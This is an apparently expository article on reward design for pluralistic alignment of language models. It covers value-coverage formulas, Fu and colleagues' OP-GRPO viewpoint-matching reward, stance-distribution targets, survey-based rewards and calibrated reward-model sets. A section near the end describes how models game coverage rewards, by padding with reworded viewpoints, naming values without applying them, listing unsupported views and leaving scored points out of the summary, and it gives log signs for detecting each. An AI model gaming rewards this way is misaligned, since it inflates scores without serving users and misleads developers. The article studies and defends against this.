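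1. Write down the distinctions that matter for the intended prompts before looking at any results. A medical assistant may need to separate a patient's own safety from public health. A finer list won't help where both sides appeal to the same narrow value, as they can on gun licensing.
2. Ask several people to label a sample of the model's responses with the finest list under consideration. Merge categories that they can't reliably tell apart or that have too few examples, unless the distinction is one from the first step. In that case, improve the definitions or collect more examples.
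3. Detect the narrow values first and merge the labels afterwards, instead of using broad groups as a filter. Check the error rate again after merging.
4. Calculate each original value's share of the maximum reward. If universalism is worth three times as much as hedonism, either give a reason for that or change the weights.
5. Score a few hundred pairs of responses with 4, 10 and 19 categories, and count how often the preferred response changes. Show those pairs to people without the scores and ask which response represents the relevant concerns better. If they usually prefer the response that the coarser list favours, the extra categories are probably rewarding repetition.
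6. Train a small model with the chosen reward and measure every narrow value before and after. Categories that always move together are candidates for merging, provided that they don't matter to different groups of people.
7. Fix the level and the weights before the main training run. Choosing them afterwards would let the developer pick whichever list shows the largest improvement.

The developer should publish the full list of values, the mapping between levels (including where it places face and humility), the weights, and the rule for merging labels. The results should also include the number of labelled cases and the agreement between annotators for each category, the coverage scores at every level the developer tried, and the share of response pairs whose order changed between levels. A rise in value coverage from 0.30 to 0.40 means little without the number of categories, because the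 same responses would score differently on another list.

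## Rewarding coverage within one response

A coverage reward can count either the values or the viewpoints in a response. No published training run appears to have used a count of Schwartz's values as its reward, and the closest ones have other aims. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values to fine-tune models towards one chosen value. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) trains models on moral dilemmas to test whether alignment needs algorithms that encourage varied output, and concludes that it doesn't necessarily. The value-count rewards below are therefore hypothetical designs that nobody seems to have tested in training. There is direct evidence on rewards that count viewpoints, mostly from Fu and colleagues.

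### Building a reward from value labels

Suppose a value detector returns E(y), the set of listed values that a response y expresses. The simplest reward is value coverage over the full list of n values:

$$r_{\text{all}}=\frac{|E(y)|}{n}$$

A second version fixes a set R(x) of values relevant to the prompt x and counts only those:

$$r_{\text{rel}}=\frac{|E(y)\cap R(x)|}{|R(x)|}$$

A developer can also cap the count at c values, so that the model gains nothing by listing more:

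$$r_{\text{cap}}=\frac{\min(|E(y)|,\,c)}{c}$$

The last version uses entropy, which is higher when a response divides its attention more evenly. If p_v is the share of the response's value mentions that express value v, then

$$r_{\text{ent}}=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home, and the developer has decided that benevolence, security, self-direction and tradition are relevant. Response A has three sentences on the father's welfare, two on his safety at night and one on his wish to decide for himself. Response B has one sentence on his welfare and one on his safety. Its other four sentences say that he could enjoy the food (hedonism), try new activities (stimulation) and win the weekly quiz (achievement), and that an expensive home would impress the neighbours (power).

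| Reward | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten values | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| All ten values, capped at four | 0.75 | 1.00 | B |
| Entropy over all ten values | 0.44 | 0.78 | B |
| Relevant values only | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| F1 for relevant values | 0.86 | 0.40 | A |

Neither the cap nor entropy helps if the reward counts irrelevant values. Counting only relevant values does help, but it doesn't penalise B's remark about the neighbours, since B would score 0.50 with or without it. The last row uses F1, a combined measure that researchers also use to test detectors. Here it equals twice the number of relevant values expressed, divided by the sum of the number of values expressed and the number of relevant values, so each irrelevant value expressed lowers the score.

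A cap or entropy can still be useful once the developer has settled which values are relevant. If eight values bear on a prompt, a cap of four lets the model write a short answer and still earn full reward. But the model can choose the same four every time, probably the ones it already favours. Entropy gives little credit for a passing mention. A simple count finds two values in a response with nine sentences on security and one on self-direction, but the response has the same entropy as one split equally among about 1.4 values. However, entropy also discourages justified emphasis. Response A would score higher if it gave each of its three values two sentences, even if the father falls every night and his safety deserves most of the answer.

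The developer has to choose the relevant values before seeing the response. Otherwise a model could raise its coverage score by leaving out most of the relevant values, since they wouldn't be counted. One way is to label the values in each prompt. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to mark which of Schwartz's ten values were present in each of 300 questions that readers had sent to an ethics column. This could miss values that the person asking has overlooked, such as a father's independence in a question that mentions only cost.

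Labelling a varied set of sample answers to each prompt would catch more of those values. The instructions in *Value FULCRA* (2023) suit this purpose. They tell an annotator to pick the relevant values from a list of 54 narrow Schwartz values and to label each one as opposed by the response, relevant but not a major focus, important, or supremely important. A developer could put a value in the relevant set if it is important in several sample answers. The label for opposition would also keep dismissive mentions from earning credit.

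### Why the reward should leave some values out

Jiang and colleagues tried to make models express several values at once without any training, by searching for a good instruction. Their method samples responses under the current instruction, keeps those that a judge model rates as expressing the intended values most clearly, and rewrites the instruction to make such responses more likely. They tested it on two sets of four of Schwartz's values rather than all ten because the ten conflict to some extent and, they wrote, "embodying all values in a single response is implausible". One set, which they called Confucianism, contained benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. The other, which they called modern liberalism, contained universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation.

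Their argument is strongest for responses that act on the values, since a letter of advice can't tell a daughter both to follow her parents' wishes and to ignore them. A response that only reports other people's reasons can include opposing values, but even then all ten rarely fit the prompt. Counting only the relevant values works for both kinds of response.

Even four values can be hard to fit into one response. The table shows results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the modern liberalism set. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly the responses expressed each value and how relevant they were to the prompt.

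| Instruction | Hedonism | Stimulation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.85 | 4.95 |
| Optimised by the search | 2.51 | 2.99 | 4.47 |
| Machine persona with fast, intuitive thinking | 2.73 | 3.11 | 2.92 |

The model expressed the most hedonism under the persona instruction, but its responses often no longer addressed the question. In a separate test with two, four, six and eight values related to helpfulness and harmlessness, average scores also tended to fall as the number of values increased.

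A long list is riskier still because the formula behind the search adds up the logarithms of the scores for each value. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give −1.39, while 0.9 and 0.1 give −2.41, although both pairs add up to 1. Used as a reward, the formula would heavily penalize responses that neglect any value on the list. That helps if every value is relevant, but a single irrelevant one could dominate the total.

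Jiang and colleagues also came close to training for value coverage. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 1,500 responses from the FULCRA data that expressed at least three of the four Confucian values. With the same plain instruction to reflect those values, the tuned model scored 3.26 and the original 3.31. After GPT-5.4 rephrased the data and expanded it to five times its size, the tuned model scored 3.78, about the same as the original model's 3.79 with the optimised instruction. For modern liberalism they found fewer than 50 suitable responses and abandoned the attempt. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of how a reward would behave. But a similar shortage could limit GRPO, because if the starting model almost never writes a response with a certain combination of values, GRPO will rarely sample one to reinforce.

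Counting relevant values doesn't record which side each value supports. On gun licensing, a developer could instead count pairs such as "security, for" and "security, against", but a list of these pairs is nearly a reference set of viewpoints.

### OP-GRPO: a reward for matched viewpoints

Fu and colleagues' method, OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic GRPO), trains one model to present many perspectives without a special prompt. It requires a reference set for every training question.

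#### Preparing the reference sets

The researchers began with 31,028 situations from ValuePrism and turned each entry into a named perspective with an explanation. In more than half of the situations, at least one perspective repeated another in different words. They cleaned the data in three steps:

1. A small sentence model flagged pairs of explanations with a similarity above 0.65.
2. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, judged each flagged pair three times, and the researchers deleted one of the two if at least two judgements found the same meaning. On 100 test pairs, this model agreed with people's labels 90.5 percent of the time.
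3. They dropped situations with only one or two perspectives. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote more to bring the number up to five, and people reviewed and edited the additions.

This left 30,781 situations, and the share without repeated entries rose from 48 to 91 percent. Repeated entries would have distorted the reward. Because matching was one-to-one, a response would have had to make the same point twice to match two identical entries and reach full coverage.

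Language models wrote nearly all of the entries that Fu and colleagues describe as human reference perspectives, so high coverage means that a response agrees with a model's list of what people might think.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 16,000 example responses written by Qwen3-14B. Each contains a list of perspectives in a fixed form and a prose summary for the user. The program that computes the coverage reward reads only the list, because its fixed form makes the matching more reliable.

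#### Matching one to one

A sentence model converts each perspective into a vector, and the similarity of two perspectives is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,328 triplets so that similarity would reflect more than a shared topic. Each triplet contains a perspective, a paraphrase of it and a different perspective on the same situation. Training pushes the first perspective's similarity to its paraphrase above its similarity to the different perspective by a set margin.

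Good similarities aren't enough, as this invented example on car-free streets shows. The rows are the viewpoints in a response and the columns are the reference set.

| | Cleaner air | Access for disabled people | Lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There would be fewer exhaust fumes." | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| "Residents would breathe more easily." | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| "Air matters, but wheelchair users need a lift to the door." | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

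If the program assigns each sentence to its closest reference, all three match the one about cleaner air. Counting matched sentences would then give the response three credits for one reference, while counting matched references would give it no credit for disabled access. Fu and colleagues solve both problems by accepting the pair with the highest similarity in the table, then deleting its row and column before looking for the next pair. Here the first pair has a similarity of 0.91. The highest remaining similarity is 0.76, which correctly matches the third sentence to disabled access. The last remaining similarity, 0.26, is below the threshold of 0.70, so coverage is two out of three. The program also masks frequent words from the question, which would otherwise make every sentence look similar.

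The researchers tested the matching on paraphrased perspectives whose correct matches they knew. The final matcher got every match in a response right 94 percent of the time. An untuned sentence model without one-to-one matching scored 73 percent, and four small language models used as judges scored 41 to 82 percent and took more than ten times as long. Those judges had at most 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might be more accurate than the matcher, though not faster.

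The matcher was right 99 percent of the time when the response had no more viewpoints than the reference set, and 87 percent when it had at least as many. It is less accurate on long lists, which a model produces when it pads its answers.

#### The three terms

For a response a, the reward is

$$R(a)=1.5\,r_{\text{cov}}(a)+0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}}(a)+R_{\text{fmt}}(a)$$

The coverage rate r_cov is the share of reference viewpoints that the matcher pairs with a viewpoint in the response. The uniqueness rate r_uniq is the number of distinct viewpoints in the response divided by the number listed, with nearly identical viewpoints grouped and counted as one. The format term R_fmt gives up to 0.1 for separating the list from the summary correctly, 0.05 for putting each line in the required form, and 0.05 for reusing the perspectives' names in the summary. It loses 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicate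 lines, but never falls below zero.

For example, two perfectly formatted responses might answer a question that has five reference viewpoints. The first lists six viewpoints, of which three match the reference set and five are distinct. The second lists ten, of which four match and five are distinct.

| | Six listed | Ten listed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage term | 1.5 × 3/5 = 0.90 | 1.5 × 4/5 = 1.20 |
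| Uniqueness term | 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 5/10 = 0.15 |
| Format term | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| **Total** | **1.35** | **1.35** |
| Total without the uniqueness term and repeat penalty | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Without the uniqueness term and the penalty, the padded response scores 0.30 higher, because its one extra match adds 0.30 and its five repeats subtract nothing. With both included, the two responses score the same.

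The tie depends on the first response keeping its full format score. That response also contains one near-repeat, so it keeps the score only if the penalty uses a stricter test for duplicates than the uniqueness term does. If the penalty applies to both responses, the first drops to 1.15 and the padded response scores higher again. The penalty is 0.2 whether a list has one duplicate or five, so after the first duplicate, only the small uniqueness term discourages adding more.

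In the actual runs, the reward rises in steps. The coverage term is 0.3 when coverage is below 0.2, and it increases to 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 as coverage reaches 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The uniqueness term is 0.3 if every viewpoint is distinct, 0.2 if more than 80 percent are, 0.1 if more than 60 percent are, and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues chose steps so that small fluctuations in similarity would not change the reward. With these steps, the shorter example response scores 1.60 and the longer one 1.50, unless the shorter one's near-repeat triggers the penalty and lowers its score to 1.40.

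Because the reward rises in steps, a response that covers four of five reference viewpoints already earns the full 1.5, and adding the fifth doesn't increase it. With ten reference viewpoints, the model can omit two without losing reward. Those will tend to be the ones it is least likely to write, which may well be the minority views that a coverage reward should protect. A developer could fix this by adding another step at full coverage.

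#### No term for validity

This reward does not penalize viewpoints that are distinct but unsupported. Suppose one response lists five distinct viewpoints, three of which match the reference set, and another lists ten, four of which match. The linear formula gives the first response 1.40 and the second 1.70, even though the second has six viewpoints outside the reference set and a validity of 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the first.

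One published example suggests that the trained models list extra viewpoints. The situation is about playing video games when there is no work to do, and it comes from the test questions with five reference viewpoints. The model lists ten, so its validity can't be higher than 0.50. None of the ten is absurd, but several are closely related, such as autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy.

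Replacing the coverage rate with F1 would give the shorter response the higher score. For viewpoints, F1 is twice the number matched divided by the sum of the number listed and the number in the reference set. The shorter response would then earn 1.5 × 6/10 = 0.90 for this term, and the longer one 1.5 × 8/15 = 0.80. Like validity, F1 penalizes sensible viewpoints that the reference set lacks, so it works better with sets that people have checked for gaps than with sets written by a model.

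#### Results

Fu and colleagues trained four open models, using 12,000 situations for the reinforcement learning stage, and tested them on 2,000 other situations. An entailment model estimated the probability that a response implied each reference viewpoint. The table gives the average probability as a percentage.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for several perspectives | After OP-GRPO |
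|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not tested | 34.0 | not trained |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 39.2 | not trained |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher after training than a prompted GPT-5.4. Training did not reduce general quality. When GPT-5.4 rated responses for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73 out of 5 and GPT-5.4's own responses averaged 4.58. The trained models also did well on Chinese translations of the questions.

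The comparison favours the trained models, though. They were trained on the same collection that the test questions came from, so they had learned to answer with values, rights and duties. The other models were prompted for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, most of which the reference sets don't contain. Prompting them for the relevant values, rights and duties would have been a fairer test. The results also don't include a model that had only the fine-tuning stage, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reward. Some of it probably did, since scores for the summaries kept rising during reinforcement learning.

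The advantage over GPT-5.4 disappears on questions from another source. OvertonBench, the 60-question benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures coverage of groups of people with similar opinions. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 on it, and the prompted GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Training still improved Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.337 with prompting alone. The two smallest Qwen models improved less, and gained only 0.015 each on the benchmark's 15 political questions.

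These scores come from an altered test. In the original, a judge model estimates whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. Fu and colleagues argue that this favours one-sided responses, so they told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. This is a reasonable check for inclusion, but a long list passes it more easily, and a reader may not feel represented by one sentence in ten. The researchers treat it as an adjusted setting, and their figures are not comparable with the original benchmark's 0.35 to 0.41.

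#### What each part contributed

To choose the weights, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with different ratios of coverage to uniqueness. The table shows results for test questions with five and with ten reference viewpoints.

| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Entailment score (5 / 10 viewpoints) | Distinct viewpoints (5 / 10 viewpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 / 42.1 | 91.4% / 89.8% |
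| 5 : 1 | 54.6 / 42.3 | 97.7% / 98.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 98.5% / 98.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 / 32.0 | 99.0% / 99.2% |

A small weight on uniqueness removed most repeats without hurting coverage. Changing the ratio of entailment weight to uniqueness weight from 5:1 to 1:1 gained about one point of uniqueness but lost more than ten points of entailment. This is probably because the easiest way to avoid repeats is to list fewer viewpoints, and a response with only one has perfect uniqueness.

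The uniqueness term also controlled response length. After about 20 training steps, responses kept getting longer without the term but settled into a stable range with it. Fu and colleagues call the growth reward hacking. The first row of the table supports this, because the extra text did not raise the entailment score. Their GRPO objective may have contributed, as it divides each response's effect by its length. A long response with a negative advantage is therefore penalized less per token than a short one.

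Matching mattered even more than the weights. On questions with five reference viewpoints, Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 after training with the full matcher. Removing one-to-one matching reduced this to 39.4, and using an untuned sentence model reduced it to 42.0. With neither improvement, training did worse than prompting alone. The trained model scored 30.1, while the untrained model scored 33.2 when prompted for several perspectives.

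### Combining several models instead

An earlier way to get many viewpoints into one response is to have different models contribute them. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that Fu and colleagues used as a baseline, gives a question to several community models, each fine-tuned on text that reflects particular perspectives. Each community model writes a comment, and another model combines the comments into one answer. Fu and colleagues used six community models based on Mistral-7B and had Qwen3-14B write the final answer.

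| | Modular Pluralism | OP-GRPO with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that work on each answer | 7 | 1 |
| Entailment score | 39.2 | 47.2 |
| Quality rating by GPT-5.4 | 4.40 | 4.73 |
| OvertonBench score, altered test | 0.389 | 0.428 |

OP-GRPO's advantage depends partly on the evaluator. With a different entailment model and ten reference viewpoints, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0, about the same as the trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B (25.8) and Llama (27.1) and higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B (24.0). On questions with five viewpoints, the trained models still scored much higher.

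Modular Pluralism has practical strengths that these scores don't measure. A developer can read the comments to see which community model supplied a viewpoint, and can add a community without retraining the model that writes the answer. If the answer omits a viewpoint, the developer can check whether it was missing from the comments or the answering model dropped it. A model trained with a coverage reward doesn't produce a record like this.

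The choice of communities limits what the system can cover. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting at the final step can recover a perspective that none of the components holds. A reference set in OP-GRPO has the same limit, and a gap there also affects the model's behaviour on every later question. Running seven models for each answer is slow and expensive for a popular assistant, but acceptable for a city council that wants a few dozen briefings. The two approaches could also work together, with a modular system writing the fine-tuning examples and a coverage reward then refining the model.

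Jiang and colleagues built a simpler version for Schwartz's values by giving one model a separate instruction for each value and then merging the comments. For the Confucian set with GPT-3.5-Turbo, this method scored 3.57, compared with 3.31 for a single plain instruction and 3.79 for their optimised one. A single well-chosen prompt may therefore provide most of the benefit of separate comments, with much less computation when the model is in use. The search for that prompt needed up to 1.5 million sampled responses and cost about $250.

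### How models game coverage rewards

Rewarding any count encourages the model to raise it in the easiest way. For example, *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks rather than values, tested a reward for the number of distinct states a model reaches while working on a problem. The number rose sharply early in training, and answer accuracy fell significantly.

When a reward counts the values a response expresses, the easiest way to raise it is to name them. Jiang and colleagues show two completions of the sentence "When my interactions are compassionate…". The first describes approaching others with kindness and building trust. The second states that such interactions uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and adds a few words about harmony. The judge gave the first completion 10, 6, 3 and 6 for the four values and the second 10, 8, 7 and 9. With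 those scores as the reward, training would favour the second completion, which does little more than name the values.

The researchers therefore multiplied each score by a relevance rating from 1 to 5 and divided by 5. The rating is low for a response that mentions values superficially or could have been written for any question. The weighting reversed the ranking of two methods on the Confucian set. Before weighting, a plain instruction to think about the values before answering averaged 4.07, compared with 3.95 for the optimised instruction. After weighting, the plain instruction averaged 3.03 and the optimised one 3.79.

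The reliability of a relevance rating depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4o, the same two methods scored 3.69 and 3.70. Three human raters who assessed a tenth of the test data gave averages of 2.93 and 3.67, much closer to GPT-4o's scores. A developer should compare the judge with human raters before training, because the model will learn to exploit whatever the judge misses.

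The search for instructions used a second safeguard that could also be used in a reward. It lowers the score of a response that resembles a general explanation of the values and raises the score of one that resembles the user's question. Removing this safeguard and the baseline responses used to calibrate it reduced the score for modern liberalism from 3.14 to 2.91.

A model can also game rewards computed from a separate list by adding points to the list that it leaves out of the summary. In OP-GRPO, only the 0.05 reward for reusing names connects the scored list to the summary that the user reads. In one published example about stealing from a corrupt government to repay its victims, the list includes the point that redistribution could reduce inequality, but the summary never mentions equality. On average, the summaries improved along with the lists, so this is more a risk to monitor than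 a failure of the method.

The following signs can help a developer recognise each problem during training.

| What the model does | Which reward allows it | Sign in the training logs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats viewpoints in new words | Coverage without a uniqueness term | Length keeps rising after the number of matched viewpoints levels off, and the share of distinct viewpoints falls |
| Names values without applying them | Value counts from a detector that reacts to labels | Value coverage rises while relevance ratings fall, and words such as "benevolence" become more common |
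| Lists unsupported views | Coverage and uniqueness without validity | The number of viewpoints listed rises faster than the number matched, while uniqueness stays high |
| Brings in values that don't fit the question | A count over the whole taxonomy | Values outside the relevant set make up a growing share of those detected |
| Leaves viewpoints out of the summary | A reward that reads only the list | Coverage rises in the list and stays flat in the summary |

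The total reward rises in all these cases, so the developer has to log each term separately, along with the raw numbers of viewpoints listed, matched and distinct. Scoring a fixed sample with a program not used in the reward also helps, as Fu and colleagues did with their entailment model. Wu and Bodhwani add that people should check automated judges, especially on perspectives that a judge may have learned little about. A viewpoint that the matcher fails to recognise looks the same in the logs as an unsupported one.

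A response that goes from one viewpoint to four has to become longer, so greater length alone is not a sign of gaming. The number of matched viewpoints per hundred tokens is a more useful measure. If responses grow from 80 tokens with one match to 320 with four, it stays at 1.25. If they reach 800 tokens with the same four matches, it drops to 0.5, and someone should read a few of them to check for gaming.

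## Rewarding a spread across responses or a chosen value profile

A coverage reward only makes sense when one response can present several positions. Campaign slogans, short stories and answers that tell the user what to do usually present only one. Developers who want pluralism in such cases can control how often each viewpoint appears across many responses, which promotes distributional pluralism. They can also reward each response for matching the values of a chosen person or group, which promotes steerable pluralism.

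### Setting a target for each viewpoint's share

Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments showed how one-sided training narrows a model's default answers, propose a way to keep the ordinary reward without that narrowing. The developer writes down a target q, such as 50 percent of answers for broad expansion of car-free streets, 30 percent for expansion with exemptions and 20 percent for no change. Training then solves

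$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p^{\pi}\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

The usual objective, J, is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The distribution p^π gives the share of the model's answers that express each viewpoint, and ε sets how far those shares may differ from the target. If ordinary training already keeps the shares within that limit, the constraint has no effect.

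The constraint changes how often each viewpoint appears but not which answers the model prefers within a viewpoint. To see why, let π* be the best model under the ordinary objective. Any other model falls short of it by KL(π‖π*)/β, where a larger β means a weaker penalty, so the best permitted model is the one closest to π*. That distance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*)+\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

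The first part compares the viewpoints' shares, and the sum compares the choice of answers within each viewpoint s. Since the target restricts only the shares, the model can reduce the sum to zero by choosing answers within each viewpoint exactly as π* does. The probability of each answer is then

$$\pi(y)=\pi^*(y)\,\frac{p(s)}{p^*(s)}$$

Suppose ordinary training produces a model that supports car-free streets in 88 percent of its answers, 66 percent clear and 22 percent rambling. An exact target of 50–50 multiplies both figures by 0.50/0.88, to 37.5 and 12.5 percent, so clear answers are still three times as common as rambling ones. Every opposing answer becomes about four times as likely.

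This also means the target does not improve the quality of minority answers. If the reward model gives high scores to weak arguments against car-free streets, the trained model will give them half the time.

#### How well a penalty protects a viewpoint

A hard limit is impractical to enforce during training, so Dierking and colleagues subtract a penalty of KL(p‖q)/η instead. A smaller η keeps the model closer to the target. The table shows the favoured viewpoint's share when the starting model and the target are both evenly split and the favoured viewpoint gets 0.2 more reward.

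| β | Ordinary training | With a target, η = 10 | With a target, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 55% |

With the extra penalty, the odds of the favoured viewpoint approach a fixed value as β grows:

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\,e^{\eta\Delta}$$

Here t is the favoured viewpoint's target share and Δ is the reward gap. Ordinary training would give the same odds if the starting model matched the target and β equalled η. The starting model's leaning therefore no longer affects the odds, but a large η leaves the minority viewpoint with little protection. At η = 10, a 50–50 target can still produce an 88–12 split.

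### Stance-distribution matching

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, works on questions that have two opposing sides, such as accepting or rejecting hierarchy. Each training update has five steps:

1. A judge model rates from 0 to 3 how strongly each question involves the chosen dimension. Only questions rated 2 or 3 count towards the target.
2. The model writes eight answers to each of eight questions.
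3. A judge places each answer to a relevant question on a scale from 1 (fully on one side) to 7 (fully on the other). It flags refusals, generic text and other unusable answers, which receive a lower score than any usable one.
4. The program estimates how common each stance has been in roughly the last 256 judged answers.
5. It adds a bonus to the ordinary reward, equal to the logarithm of the stance's target share minus the logarithm of its recent share, divided by η.

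If the target gives a stance 25 percent of answers and the stance has appeared in only 10 percent, an answer with that stance earns a bonus of 0.92 when η is 1. If the stance has appeared in 50 percent, the answer loses 0.69. Both amounts are large compared with the ordinary reward. In the reward models that Dierking and colleagues trained on unanimous labels, the median gap between the two sides ranged from 0.08 to 0.50.

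They tested the method in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, an ordinary reward model gave higher scores to one side of one dimension, while the bonus controlled the spread of responses along another.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Side favoured by the reward model | Achievement | Indulgence |
| Probability of that side, first checkpoint to last | 43% to 97% | 82% to 91% |
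| Dimension with a target spread | Acceptance of hierarchy | Individualism |
| KL divergence from the target, before and after | 0.58 to 0.24 | 1.12 to 0.67 |

In both runs, the spread moved about halfway to the target, or somewhat less, while the other reward continued to work. The second run made less progress because many questions about individualism also involve indulgence, so the two signals pulled some answers in different directions. The same judge model supplied the bonus and measured the result. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

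Neither target gave any weight to the midpoint of the scale, which stands for a balanced answer. In the second run, most of the improvement came from reducing balanced answers from 24 to 14 percent. A coverage reward would do the opposite. A developer who wants some answers to present both sides has to give the midpoint some weight in the target.

The method also matches the target across all relevant questions together rather than on each question. A model could therefore match an even split by always defending hierarchy at work and always rejecting it at home. Dierking and colleagues consider pooled matching the more natural goal, since a user rarely needs a different stance each time they repeat a question. But in this example, everyone who asks about work would read only the defense of hierarchy. The proof that choices within a viewpoint stay the same does not cover pooled matching either.

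The bonus also works poorly when a viewpoint has almost vanished. Like GRPO, the algorithm compares the eight answers to a question with one another. If all eight take the same stance, they receive nearly the same bonus, so the bonus has almost no effect on that question.

### Rewarding answers that the model gives too rarely

When survey data exist for a question, the respondents' answers can serve as the training target. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer survey questions as people in 14 countries do, and compared several training signals, including two simple rewards.

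One reward, used with the PPO algorithm, equals the share of respondents who gave the same answer as the model. This encourages the model to give only the most common answer rather than match the population's spread of answers. If respondents split 50/30/20, a model that always gives the top answer receives an average reward of 0.50, while one that reproduces the split receives 0.38.

The other reward, which they used with GRPO, compares the survey with the model's current answers:

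$$r(y)=\log p_{\text{survey}}(y)-\log p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

The program estimates p_model from the group of sampled answers, adding half a count to each option, and limits the reward to between −2 and 2. Suppose eight sampled answers include five for broad expansion, two for exemptions and one for no change. With a 50/30/20 target, each answer receives a reward of −0.15, 0.13 or 0.24 respectively. If the no-change option is missing from the sample, no answer can receive its bonus, so this reward also depends on the model occasionally producing rare answers.

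The researchers scored how closely the models' answer distributions matched the surveys, with 100 as a perfect match. The prompts described a person by country and one to four attributes: gender, education, marital status, and urban or rural residence. The table gives averages over those four levels of detail.

| Training signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Share of respondents who agree (PPO) | 80.3 | 76.5 |
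| Bonus for answers given too rarely (GRPO) | 83.4 | 78.4 |
| Most common answer for each kind of person | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| Effect of changing one attribute | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| The last two combined (ACE-Align) | 85.7 | 83.4 |

The bonus for rare answers helped Llama but not Qwen, while rewarding agreement made both models worse. The two rewards also used different algorithms, which may explain some of the difference in results.

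ACE-Align trains the model in two steps without using either reward. It first trains the model to predict the most common answer for each kind of person. It then changes one attribute at a time, such as urban to rural, and trains the model to shift its answers as much as the survey answers shift. This gave the best average on both models, but not the best score for every country. With two attributes in the prompt, Llama scored 79.2 for Ethiopia after ACE-Align and 85.2 after training with the bonus. On Llama, ACE-Align's average lead over the bonus was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

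### Using several reward models

A developer can also preserve annotators' disagreement in the reward. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small weighted set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In practice, Halpern and colleagues minimise the average squared difference between this weight and this share.

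If 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a single reward model that ranks A higher is treated as predicting that 100 percent do, so its squared error is 0.16. Two reward models can reduce the error to zero if the one that ranks A higher has a weight of 0.6 and the one that ranks B higher has a weight of 0.4. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward.

The number of reward models doesn't have to grow with the number of annotators. If a developer could copy the preferences of k annotators chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators would bring it to at most 0.01. But finding a perfectly calibrated set of models can be computationally intractable, even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first on the share of votes for each answer, train each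 later one on the errors that remain, and readjust the weights after each addition. The method needs several votes on each pair but no information about who the annotators are.

On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that always picks one answer, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison somewhat understates what a single reward model can do, because an ordinary one can represent a 60–40 split by giving the two answers similar scores. But optimisation turns small gaps in score into large majorities, so a language model trained on that reward model may still stop giving the minority's answer. Halpern and colleagues also had the reward models in each set rank new sampled answers, as a substitute for training a language model on each. The rankings differed, which suggests that the reward models had learned distinct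 preferences.

A developer can combine an answer from every resulting language model for Overton pluralism, choose the model that suits the user for steerable pluralism, or draw a model at random according to its weight for distributional pluralism.

Matching people's preferences between pairs of answers does not guarantee a match on larger sets. Suppose half of a city's residents rank the options for car-free streets as expansion, exemptions, no change, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and exemptions are nobody's first choice. In a second city, residents are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so every pair also splits 50–50, but exemptions are the first choice of a third of residents. The two cities look the same in pairwise data, so a calibrated set might never recommend exemptions in the second city, even though a third of residents prefer them.

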